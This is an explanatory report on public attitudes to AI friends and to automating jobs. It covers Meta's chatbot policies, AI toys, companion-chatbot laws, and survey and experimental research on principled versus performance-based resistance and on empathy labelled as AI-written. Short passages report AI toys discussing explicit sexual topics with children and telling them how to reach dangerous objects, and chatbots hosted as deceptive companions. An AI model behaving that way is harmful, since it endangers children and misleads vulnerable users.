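His remarks were more cautious than many of the headlines about them. He said that AI would probably not replace in-person relationships, which are better in many ways "when you can have them," but that many people have less connection than they want. He gave the example of people who already ask Meta's chatbot how to raise a problem with a girlfriend or a boss, then have the conversation themselves. That use assists human interaction, but he also looked forward to an AI that people could talk to over an always-on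 video link, which would be much closer to replacing it.

Zuckerberg argued that people know what is valuable in their lives, so when someone values an AI friend and an outsider disapproves, the outsider is usually wrong. He expected the stigma to fade as society found ways to describe what these users gain.

Patel mostly agreed, but he doubted that people who spend hours on TikTok would say they were happy with that time. Friendship raises a related difficulty. A man who moves to a new city and talks to a chatbot every evening may be right that it makes his evenings better, but he can't easily tell whether he would otherwise have joined a football team and met somebody.

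The figure of three friends is also doubtful. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* found that it resembles a result from a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Quartz compares it with Pew's 2023 survey, in which 40% of adults had three friends or fewer and 38% had five or more, so the median was four. Zuckerberg's wider point doesn't depend on the exact number, though, since 8% told Pew they had no friends.

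Users of X and Instagram pushed back against the idea of AI friends, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Envisions a Future Where Your Friends Are AI Chatbots*. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Justin McLeod, the head of the dating app Hinge, argued that AI friends undermine real human connection and compared them to fatty food. McLeod had a commercial reason to object, but his comparison describes the worry fairly. It implies that an AI friend could satisfy a craving for company while leaving the person worse off.

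Other critics focused on Meta. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* criticized the company for already hosting deceptive and harmful AI companions on its platform. Someone could make that criticism and still accept AI friends from a more careful company.

Almost a billion people use Meta's AI across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to the same Entrepreneur article. Meta builds the assistant into apps that people open every day, so the figure includes people who only asked it for something like a recipe. Meta could therefore easily offer the public an AI friend, but the figure doesn't measure how many people want one.

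### What Meta did next

Within months, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document suggesting that the company's guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Fortune (2025) that the examples Reuters reported were inaccurate and that it had removed them. According to The Decoder, Meta also said its chatbots would stop discussing sensitive topics with teenagers.

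In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off all of their teenagers' private chats with AI characters (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). Before those controls were ready, Meta temporarily suspended teenagers' access to its existing characters worldwide, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. The suspension applied to anyone who had given a teenager's date of birth, and to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software classified as younger. Teenagers could still use the general assistant.

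Most of Meta's later changes concern that assistant, and they give parents more information. In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents*, 2026). In October it extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app. Parents who turn this on can see the topics their teenager has asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

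Showing parents only the topics leaves teenagers some privacy, which matters if they are asking about their sexuality or a problem at home. But a mother might learn only that her son has asked about friendship, and not whether he wanted help making up with a classmate or was telling the chatbot that it was his only friend.

These measures were a response to fears about safety. Only the suspension of AI characters removed the artificial friends themselves, and Meta planned to bring back a new version with parental controls. None of the measures applied to adults or involved retracting Zuckerberg's prediction.

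### Friends for children

In June 2025, OpenAI and Mattel, the maker of Barbie, announced that they would develop AI products together, but no toy from the partnership reached shops that year. Smaller companies were already selling AI toys, which use a language model to hold open-ended conversations with a child.

U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, tested four leading AI toys. According to Brookings, the testers found toys discussing explicit sexual topics and telling users how to get at dangerous household objects. Several US senators then wrote to manufacturers to ask what safeguards they had. FoloToy stopped selling its talking teddy bear, Kumma, after PIRG published its results in November 2025, but put it back on sale within weeks.

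Older talking dolls could say only what their makers had recorded, so a company could check every sentence before selling them. A language model composes a new reply each time. The maker can filter the replies and test thousands of them, but a four-year-old may still say something that nobody tested. FoloToy's quick return to the market suggests that the company thought it could fix this problem.

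Some critics object to the friendship itself, so better filters would not satisfy them. Dana Suskind of the University of Chicago says young children lack the concepts to understand what an AI companion is. Brookings cites research by the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which found that the youngest children are the most likely to attribute human thoughts and emotions to technology. In September 2025, researchers cautioned that there was too little evidence to determine how AI companions affect babies and toddlers. The toys stayed on the market, which Brookings still described as booming in April 2026.

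Children can also come across AI friends through advertisements. In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, Redeker (2026) writes that her daughter, then about seven, was playing a marble-rolling game when an advertisement appeared for an AI friend app. The girl tapped to download it, which sent a request to her mother's phone, and came upstairs to ask. "Mom, I can talk to it about my day when you're not around," she told Redeker, a stay-at-home mother who was nearly always around.

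Redeker refused, and told her daughter that the app was a computer pretending to be a friend, and that it could not hug her or turn up when something went wrong. Then she put both children's tablets in a closet. The children complained for a week before taking up drawing, crafts and playing with the neighbours.

The parental controls kept the app off the tablet, but the ad had already persuaded the girl, through a game her mother had approved, that she needed someone to talk to. Redeker now runs an online platform that advises parents about technology, so she has an interest in the subject, and other children may not adapt as easily. Her daughter's reaction is still a useful contrast to the subway graffiti, because the seven-year-old thought the word "friend" sounded fun and adults in New York were insulted by it.

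### Age limits and laws

Like Meta, Character.AI moved to restrict minors. In October 2025, it announced that it would ban people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. Fortune reported that the company was under pressure from regulators at the time. Such a ban depends on knowing users' ages, but a 15-year-old can enter a false date of birth, and software that estimates age will sometimes lock out an adult.

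States have also begun to regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, leaves adults free to treat a chatbot as a friend. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think they were talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

New York went further for people under 18 in October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law against unsafe chatbot features. As Redeker summarises it, the law bans chatbots that pretend to be human or build emotional dependency. From 2027, a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions or opinions, or that it has an actual relationship with the child.

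That last rule comes closer than parental alerts or content filters to addressing the objection that a machine can't be a friend. A chatbot could break the law by telling a child that it cared about her, even if its advice was safe and sensible. "Emotional dependency" will be harder to judge. A company can remove the sentence "I'm your friend" from a chatbot's replies, but a child might still come to depend on a program because it is patient and available at any hour. As Redeker describes it, the rule applies to what chatbots do, so it might not have stopped the advertisement in the marble game.

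### Selling human company instead

The hostility to Friend gave other advertisers an opportunity. Heineken parodied the subway posters and urged people to meet offline, according to AI CERTs. Heineken could side with the graffiti writers at little risk, because beer ads have long shown friends drinking together.

McLeod's criticism of Zuckerberg did something similar for Hinge, whether or not he meant it as marketing. Both companies profit when people go out to meet someone, so neither is a neutral judge of AI friendship. Their messages suggest they expected the public to prefer human company to AI. Without sales figures or a test of the ads, nobody can say whether the messages led anyone to buy a beer or join a dating app.

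Advertisements for human contact can also fail to help the lonely people Zuckerberg was talking about, who want more friends than they have. A poster that recommends inviting someone for a drink does little for a person who has nobody to invite.

### What people objected to

The graffiti and the criticism of Meta contain several different complaints, and a company could answer some of them without giving up on artificial friends.

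| Complaint | Example | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can't be a friend | "Make a real friend" | Selling the product as something else, at most |
| It spies on people | "AI surveillance slop" | Recording less, and only with consent |
| It is dangerous | A warning that AI will promote suicide | Filters, age limits and alerts |
| It exploits lonely people | Accusations that Friend profits from loneliness | A different business model or different advertising |
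| AI in general does harm | "AI is burning the world around you" | Little that one companion company could do |

Adam Alter, a marketing professor at New York University, told the *Times* that Friend's name was a large part of its problem. In his view, presenting AI friendship as equal to or better than the real thing contradicts people's sense that nonhuman agents can't simulate genuine friendship.

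Privacy was at least as prominent in the graffiti. *Vandals deface ads for AI necklaces that listen to all your conversations*, which reviewed an online archive of the defaced posters, found that much of the criticism was about spying. One rider rewrote an ad's promise to watch a whole series as a promise to steal the reader's information, data and identity. Friend's terms of service gave riders some grounds for suspicion. Roytburg found that under these terms the company could record sound and video in the background, gather data on people's faces and voices, and train AI on what it collected. Schiffmann said that Friend wasn't training on users' data and had included the clause only to protect itself.

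The pendant's microphone picks up people who never agreed to use the device, a privacy problem that chatbots on phones mostly don't raise. Charlotte Vautier, a French journalist who tried one, told AFP that she had to tick boxes agreeing to record those around her without asking them. Although she objected to the recording, she rather enjoyed the pendant's company, comparing it to "an old buddy who's honest with you."

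Some of the anger had little to do with companionship. Fabrice Epelboin, a French technology specialist, told AFP that opponents of AI find it easier to attack a metro poster than a data centre in a distant suburb. Friend's ads were within reach and had room for graffiti. Nobody has counted how often each complaint appears in the graffiti, so it is poor evidence of how many people reject AI friendship itself.

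### Hostility and continued use

Reactions on a website that let visitors deface a virtual Friend poster seemed to depend on who was visiting. The site received nearly 6,000 submissions in less than a week. Its creator, Marc Mueller, told the *Times* that early visitors came mostly from the technology world and were split fairly evenly between positive and negative. As the site attracted more attention, hostility toward Friend and AI came to dominate. The later visitors may have been closer to the general public, or the site may have begun to attract people who were already angry.

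Surveys recruit people more carefully, and YouGov's April poll also found that most Americans would not consider talking to AI for companionship. Still, about one adult in twenty, or millions of people, uses a chatbot for company.

Few of those users chose a product sold as a friend. Most of the companion users in Elon's survey relied on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person can open ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet, mention a bad day at work and end up talking about it for an hour without deciding to get an AI friend. A buyer of the Friend pendant has to decide that first, then pay for the device and wear it in front of other people. General chatbots are also cheaper, more familiar and less likely to record a stranger, so their popularity doesn't prove that the word "friend" put people off.

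## Do people reject AI because it performs badly or on principle?

A New Yorker who wrote "make a real friend" on a poster for Friend, an AI pendant, may have thought that today's chatbots are poor company, or may have believed that no machine should take a friend's place. A better chatbot could change that person's mind only if the objection was to how well chatbots perform.

Researchers describe resistance to AI as performance-based if it fades once people hear that the AI does a job better or more cheaply than a person. They call it principle-based if it remains however well the AI performs, because people consider its use wrong. For most jobs, Americans' resistance seems to depend largely on performance. Childcare, therapy and religious ministry are among the exceptions, and they resemble the uses of AI that caused the outcries over family and friendship.

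### Algorithm aversion

An older explanation for why people refuse AI is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's judgement even when it is better than a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In several experiments, participants used application data to forecast how well business students would do, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform, including its mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people used an imperfect model more willingly if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

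In algorithm aversion, people reject AI because of how it performs, but they may judge its performance unfairly. A mother who catches ChatGPT in one mistake about fevers might stop using it, yet forgive her paediatrician for a similar one. She might then keep avoiding ChatGPT even after the problem is fixed.

Doubts about performance can also sound like principles. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (2023) reports that people were less willing to let AI rate their moral character if they expected it to get the rating wrong. They also underestimated how many others share their moral outlook, and they believed that AI would be less accurate for unusual people. Someone who says "a machine could never understand me" may therefore be predicting that the machine would be inaccurate, which a good enough machine could disprove.

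In the forecasting experiments, a forecast's value depended only on its accuracy. The results are therefore weak evidence about activities like telling a bedtime story or talking with a friend, where people may care who is taking part. Algorithm aversion also doesn't explain why Americans are more willing to accept AI in police work than in matchmaking.

Accuracy also can't remove every unpleasant effect of dealing with a machine. *Dehumanization risks associated with artificial intelligence use* (Dang and Liu, 2026) reviews evidence that AI can make people feel like objects. Patients diagnosed by an AI health app were more likely to feel this way than patients who saw a professional.

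### Friis and Riley's survey of 940 occupations

*Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, is the most direct attempt to separate the two kinds of resistance. Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults, using quotas to match the sample to the census. Each participant gave ten ratings, for a total of 23,570 across 940 occupations.

According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Friis and Riley asked each participant to judge an occupation twice, first considering AI with its current abilities and then imagining AI that does the job better than humans and costs less. Someone who opposes an AI bookkeeper in the first case but accepts one in the second was objecting to its performance, while someone who refuses both times probably has another objection.

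To find out whether people object to AI on moral grounds, Friis and Riley developed a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7. It measures how strongly someone believes that using AI for a job is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits, and draws on ideas of human dignity, betrayal and absolute prohibition. A person with a high score for therapists, for example, might consider an AI therapist a betrayal of the patient even if the patient recovered.

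The public supported automating 30% of occupations with AI's current abilities, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper. People still opposed automating another 12% because they found it morally repugnant.

| Public response to automation | Share of occupations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support it with current AI | 30% | 282 |
| Support it only if AI is better and cheaper | 28% | 263 |
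| Do not support it, but do not treat it as off-limits | 30% | 282 |
| Treat it as off-limits | 12% | 113 |

The 30% of jobs in the third row, calculated as the remainder from the published percentages, don't fit neatly under either performance or principle. The prospect of better and cheaper AI did not win public support for automating these jobs, yet people didn't find automation repugnant enough to rule it out. Raters may have disagreed, with some objecting on principle and others happy to see the job automated. Some may not have believed in the superior AI they were asked to imagine. Others may have had practical worries, such as unemployment, that a more capable machine does not remove and can make worse. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) describes workers who resist AI, and fear for jobs is a common theme among them.

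The repugnance scores show more clearly what people want to protect.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
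| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The skill a job requires doesn't explain whether people accept automating it. Biostatisticians need years of training and their errors can harm patients, but people find automating their work about as acceptable as automating a switchboard operator's. The jobs people want to reserve for humans don't all involve caring for someone, either. Judges have authority over people, and an athletic victory would mean little if a machine had won it. Among these jobs, the work of childcare workers, clergy and family therapists most resembles what AI companions and parenting tools offer.

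Support for AI in one of these fields can still be fairly high if people do not have to choose between a human and a machine. Nearly half of Pew's respondents accepted AI in mental health support, although therapists are near the top of the repugnance list. Pew asked about any role for AI, including helping a therapist with notes, whereas Friis and Riley's automation question was about replacing the worker. The same difference may explain why Friis and Riley include fraud examiners among their "moral friction zones", where the public rejects capable AI, even though most of Pew's respondents would let AI help search for fraud.

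Friis and Riley also found that the occupations people most want to protect tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate number of white workers and women. Whatever its moral basis, public resistance could therefore preserve some economic and racial inequality while helping women keep their jobs.

### How reliable are the ratings?

The 23,570 ratings cover 940 occupations, an average of about 25 ratings each. If half of 25 people support automating a job, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/25), or nearly 20 percentage points. The margin for a repugnance score depends on how much people disagree. If individual scores typically differ from the average by two points, the margin would be about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale.

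Automating clergy may therefore be no more repugnant than automating athletes, whose average is only 0.39 points lower. But the gap between clergy and file clerks is 3.74 points, which is far too large to be due to chance. The study is good evidence about broad groups of jobs but weak on any single job.

Small samples can also affect the 12%. Chance pushes some ordinary jobs' average scores toward the extremes, so unless a researcher corrects for this, the number of occupations that seem firmly off-limits will probably be slightly too high. The jump from 30% to 58% is harder to explain by chance because it appears across hundreds of jobs.

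There is independent evidence that people weigh both consequences and principles. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability together predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable people found these uses, and all five contributed to the prediction. Risk and benefit depend a lot on performance, but a better product is not necessarily more honest or natural.

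The 91.4% applies to differences between uses of AI, and individuals are much harder to predict. People may also call a use "unnatural" because they already dislike it. Even so, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found that people were about as reluctant to hand over an elderly parent's care as to hand over decisions about jobs and health. Relying on a robot to care for an elderly parent, including keeping the parent company, had an average rating of 2.82, compared with 2.73 for AI hiring without human review and 2.98 for AI medical advice without a professional.

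### Moral opposition to AI

Friis and Riley compare occupations. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at New York University, and her colleagues instead ask which people object to AI on moral grounds and whether those objections affect their behavior. Their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports four studies.

Study 1 of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* measured moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies with long histories of moral opposition. Another version of the paper reports that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But headlines show how journalists write about AI, and readers may not share their moral concern.

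The next three surveys asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed a given use outright, so opponents were always in the minority. The researchers then looked for three signs that an objection was moral:

- Consequence insensitivity means opposing a use however great its benefits.
- Quantity insensitivity means treating a little of it as no more acceptable than a lot.
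- Universalism means considering it wrong everywhere, including in places where most people approve.

Most opponents showed these signs. In particular, most said that proof of benefit would not change their minds. A majority of opponents would be at least 22% of everyone surveyed for the most opposed use, which 44% opposed, but could be as little as 3% for the least opposed. An early abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported such majorities for AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI, three of the four uses in the first two studies.

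People who opposed one use also tended to oppose the others. In the researchers' statistical models, a single underlying attitude toward AI explained these answers better than separate judgements about each use. This can be consistent with the large differences Friis and Riley found between clergy and file clerks, because a person may be more hostile to AI than her neighbours in every area and still agree with them that an AI priest is worse than an AI clerk. The shared attitude might also include a general distrust of technology companies, which is not quite the same as moral conviction.

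Moral opponents typically gave practical reasons for their opposition. The researchers take this as a sign that people have moral feelings first and find arguments afterwards. If so, surveys that ask people why they dislike AI will undercount principled objections, because someone who finds AI companions degrading may complain about their privacy policies instead. But that person might sincerely care about privacy too. People with several objections can keep opposing a product after a company answers one of them, and that alone does not show that their other objections are excuses.

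Study 4 is the most valuable part because it measured behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back, 75 or 573 days after the survey, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. AI use was 42% lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in a person's earlier moralization score. Some people were therefore willing to give up a benefit to avoid AI, as those with real moral convictions might.

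The long gap makes it unlikely that the task caused the earlier opinions. It doesn't prove that moral objections led people to avoid AI, since those with strong objections may also have had less practice with it or doubted that it could grade well. Grading also doesn't involve a friend or child, so the drop in use might be larger or smaller for an AI companion.

People who oppose AI on moral grounds may attract more attention than their numbers warrant. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, makes this point in his introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), calling them a minority "despite how loud they are."

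### What would change people's minds?

Friis and Riley offered participants a better and cheaper AI. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) instead let participants name their own conditions. They recruited 197 people online and described five uses of AI to each, either all in human jobs or all for personal health. Participants said whether each AI should be developed, explained why, and completed a sentence about what would change their decision. They also said whether they would use it.

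Mun and colleagues scored each yes as 1 and each no as −1, so adding 1 to the average score and dividing by 2 gives the share who said yes. The AI teacher's average of −0.24 means that 38% were in favour.

| Use of AI | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Medical advice | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
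| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

The AI teacher was the only use that a majority opposed. Some participants said it would lack human sympathy or that children need contact with people. Others saw benefits, such as lessons for children too ill to leave their beds. Slightly more people said they would use the AI teacher than said it should be built, but a five-point gap among 100 people could be due to chance.

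Mun and colleagues sorted the explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, which concerns results, and rule-based reasoning, which treats an act as right or wrong in itself. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the explanations and checked its labels against human labels for 100 of them. Cost-benefit reasoning was more common overall. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the AI teacher (30%) and the AI lawyer (22%), and people who used it were more likely to oppose the technology.

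Objections on principle can be hard to separate from objections about performance. One participant wrote, "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly." Mun and colleagues give this as an example of rule-based reasoning, but it is also a prediction about learning. If children learned just as well from an AI teacher, this participant might drop the objection or discover that learning was never the main concern.

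For personal health, 53% of answers about what would change the participant's mind mentioned how well the AI worked, and 37% mentioned its effects on society. For human jobs, 43% mentioned how well the AI worked and 45% mentioned its effects on society. One participant who supported the AI teacher would turn against it if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. Making that AI much better at teaching would not necessarily address this worry, and might even make schools more likely to replace teachers.

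Roughly 29% of all answers were against developing the AI, and only about 7% offered no condition that would change the participant's mind. Even if all of those 7% came from opponents, at most about a quarter of opponents were immovable, compared with the majority in Oldemburgo de Mello's surveys.

The wording probably explains part of this difference. A sentence that begins "This AI should be developed if" encourages people to think of a condition, while a question about opposing AI regardless of its benefits encourages a firm stand. Mun and colleagues also asked about different products, which did not include AI friends or romantic partners.

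Some of the conditions would leave the original objection in place. One participant would accept the benefits interviewer if it only assisted officials by reading and screening applications, and people still made the decisions. This participant still objects to AI replacing an official.

### Customer service

Customer service is a good test because many people say they want a human agent, even though they seldom have a lasting relationship with one. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64% said they would prefer that companies not use AI in customer service. The most common concern was that it would become harder to reach a person, and fewer customers worried about lost jobs or wrong answers.

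Customers probably prefer human agents mainly because humans can solve problems that a bot can't, rather than on principle. If a refund arrives within two minutes, a customer has little reason to care who sent it. Switchboard operators, whose work includes answering services, have one of the lowest scores on Friis and Riley's repugnance scale, and IT support was the most accepted of the five jobs that Mun and colleagues described. Friis and Riley also place cashiers in a "latent zone", where public acceptance is ahead of what AI can currently do.

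In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. By May 2025, it was recruiting human agents again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a human.

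Klarna kept the assistant and added people for customers who wanted them, though news reports often treated this as a defeat for AI. His complaint about quality points to performance. The promise of a human is more ambiguous, since it could be meant for difficult cases or for customers who simply prefer people. Klarna's decision also reflects what one company thought its customers wanted, which is weaker evidence than comparing customers who had the choice with those who did not.

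Customer service sometimes involves more than solving a problem. A widow who calls to close her late husband's account may want a kind word from someone who understands what she has lost. She might refuse AI for that call and happily use it the next day to change her address. Surveys about "customer service" in general combine both kinds of request.

### How far can these studies be trusted?

Friis and Riley's results depend on people being able to imagine AI that is better than a human at a given job. That is easy for filing, but "better" is less clear for childcare, because many parents would count affection for the child as part of the job and may not believe that a machine can have any. Their refusal would then look principled when it was a doubt about performance. The order of the questions may have biased the results in the opposite direction, since participants who rated a job once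 and then heard that the AI had improved may have felt expected to become more positive. Experiments on framing show that small changes in wording can also shift answers.

Behaviour can differ from either answer. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) compares workers' wishes about automation with records of how people used the chatbot Claude in late 2024 and early 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. This shows that a stated wish predicts use poorly, though the wishes could still be sincere, since some of these workers may have lacked suitable tools.

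Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment that addresses part of the problem. They plan to ask about 1,500 American adults how much better AI would have to be, in performance, equal treatment or cost, before they accepted it in roles such as judging or controlling weapons. Someone who would accept AI if it were 10% better has a very different objection from someone who would refuse it at any level of improvement, but both might answer "no" in an ordinary poll. The experiment also includes a donation task with real money, so participants would have something at stake.

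Attitudes toward AI in jobs are also an imperfect guide to attitudes toward AI in relationships. Friis and Riley's survey covered only jobs, so nobody rated "mother" or "friend". Childcare workers come closest, but parents already pay them to do some of the parenting. Someone who would refuse an AI nanny would presumably refuse an AI mother too, so the high score for childcare may understate objections to replacing a parent. The score is weaker evidence about AI friends, because many lonely people would use one without replacing anyone.

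An occupation also contains many tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers considered 844 tasks separately and welcomed automation for some, particularly when it would free time for more valuable work. A childcare worker might gladly let AI write the daily attendance report but be appalled at letting it comfort a crying toddler. The public might agree with her about both tasks, but a single rating for "childcare workers" can't show that.

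The same applies to clergy, the occupation at the top of the repugnance list. Zheng (2026) predicts in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that religious people may be more open to AI advice, partly because their traditions encourage them to seek moral guidance from clergy and other sources. A believer could ask a chatbot about forgiveness and still insist that only a priest can hear a confession.

Even sincere principles can change. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans thought life insurance was profane because it put a price on death. By the end of the century, as the sociologist Viviana Zelizer described in *Morals and Markets* (1979), buying it had become part of being a responsible father. Dong (2026), in *Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, also found that the occupations people fear handing to AI differ by country, so today's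 American answers are not universal. Familiarity might soften objections too, which is one possible reason parents whose children use AI toys daily are more open to AI companionship.

Other moral objections have lasted or grown stronger. Opposition to genetically modified food has survived for decades, including among people who eat it without knowing. Child labour was once ordinary in America, but most Americans now find it repugnant, even when a child's wages would help the family. We can't tell from a survey taken in 2025 whether people who refuse AI childcare today will come to seem like the critics of life insurance or like the early opponents of child labour.

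## Why do people value the same words less when they come from AI?

Friis and Riley had to ask people to imagine an AI that outperforms humans, and some participants may not have managed it. Psychologists can avoid this problem by showing everyone the same message, but telling half of the participants that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. Since the words are identical, any difference between the groups' average ratings, beyond chance, comes from the label. This difference is called the source label effect. In most experiments on sympathy and advice, people rate a message somewhat lower when they believe it came from AI, even though they often prefer AI's wording when they don't know who wrote it.

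### Separating the words from their author

To compare the effect of the label with the quality of the writing, researchers need messages by both people and AI, and have to test each message under both labels. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) did this with 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, 50 written by people and 50 by OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers picked the most human-sounding texts from each group so that style would be less likely to reveal the author.

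In the second experiment, 500 people each rated how satisfied they would be with the advice in five of these texts, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person's five texts were either all labeled as human-written or all labeled as AI-written, regardless of their actual source.

| What differs | Higher average | Lower average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real author | GPT-4, 4.05 | Person, 3.46 | 0.59 |
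| The label | "Human", 3.91 | "AI", 3.60 | 0.31 |

The first row averages across both labels, so it measures the quality of the words. The second averages across both real authors, so it measures the value readers place on the source. In this experiment, the words mattered nearly twice as much as the label. Subtracting one gap from the other suggests that correctly labelled GPT-4 advice would still score about 0.28 points higher than correctly labelled human advice. In the first experiment, which had 641 participants, those two combinations averaged 3.91 and 3.64, a difference of 0.27.

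The label's effect in the first experiment was not statistically significant, and Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence of a bias against AI is limited. That may be too strong, because people seem to rate AI lower when they notice the label. Nearly a third of the first experiment's recruits could not remember which label they had seen and had to be left out. When the researchers repeated the label on every page of the second experiment and added an icon, an effect appeared. They also used a strict 1% threshold for significance. At the usual 5%, the label's effect would have been significant for all four ratings in the second experiment.

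### Sympathy from a person or a machine

Those participants were judging advice about an imaginary breakup. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, asked people about their own emotional experiences, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to humans. People found the "human" replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

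In the first of these studies, 725 participants learned that they were paired with either an AI or another participant. They described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. The researchers reported the label effect as Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

*d* = (average with human label − average with AI label) / standard deviation

Researchers divide the difference in average ratings by the standard deviation to get *d*, which lets them compare studies that use different scales. Rubin and colleagues found a *d* of 0.34 for empathy. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person in the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person in the "AI" group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

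Zhao (2025), a Stanford doctoral student, repeated the study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, and found a *d* of 0.47 among 272 people. With so few participants, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the effect may be no larger than in the original study. The statistical output gives average empathy ratings of 9.15 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label. Zhao's written summary gives slightly lower averages for both, but the human label is still ahead. Both groups rated the replies highly, and the AI label lowered the ratings only a little.

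The label mattered more for some kinds of empathy than others. Psychologists commonly divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person. Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to write replies that each emphasised one of the three. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated the understanding replies almost the same whichever label they saw, but rated the sharing and caring replies lower when they thought an AI had written them. A woman whose dog has died might accept "It makes sense that the house feels empty" from a chatbot, but find "My heart aches for you" harder to accept because she doesn't believe the chatbot feels anything.

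Merely suspecting that AI was involved can have a similar effect. Some participants who saw the human label guessed that AI had helped with the reply, though nobody had suggested it, and the more strongly they believed this, the less empathy they perceived. Zhao looked for the same pattern and found no clear sign of it, perhaps because the sample was smaller.

### Waiting for a human reply

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the person's reply. Some would wait that long for a human to read about their experience without replying, according to *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the paper.

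Those who chose to wait expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Nautilus reported that 60% chose the AI. That seems inconsistent with the published paper's summary, which says people consistently chose humans when seeking emotional engagement.

A reply that arrives in two years can't help someone who is quarrelling with their sister this week, and participants in an online study give up very little by agreeing to wait for it. Their choice is therefore better evidence of what they value than of how long they would really wait. Some participants only wanted a person to read what they had written, which better wording in a reply could not have given them.

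### When readers don't know the author, and when they choose

When answers are unlabeled, people often rate AI's above those written by humans. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which health professionals compared doctors' and AI's answers to medical questions from an internet forum, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's answers in 78.6% of 585 comparisons and also found them more empathic.

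Doctors who answer strangers for free may not try very hard to comfort them. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, made the test harder by including replies from trained crisis responders. Outside readers still found the AI's replies more compassionate, even when labels showed who wrote each one. But these readers were judging replies meant for someone else.

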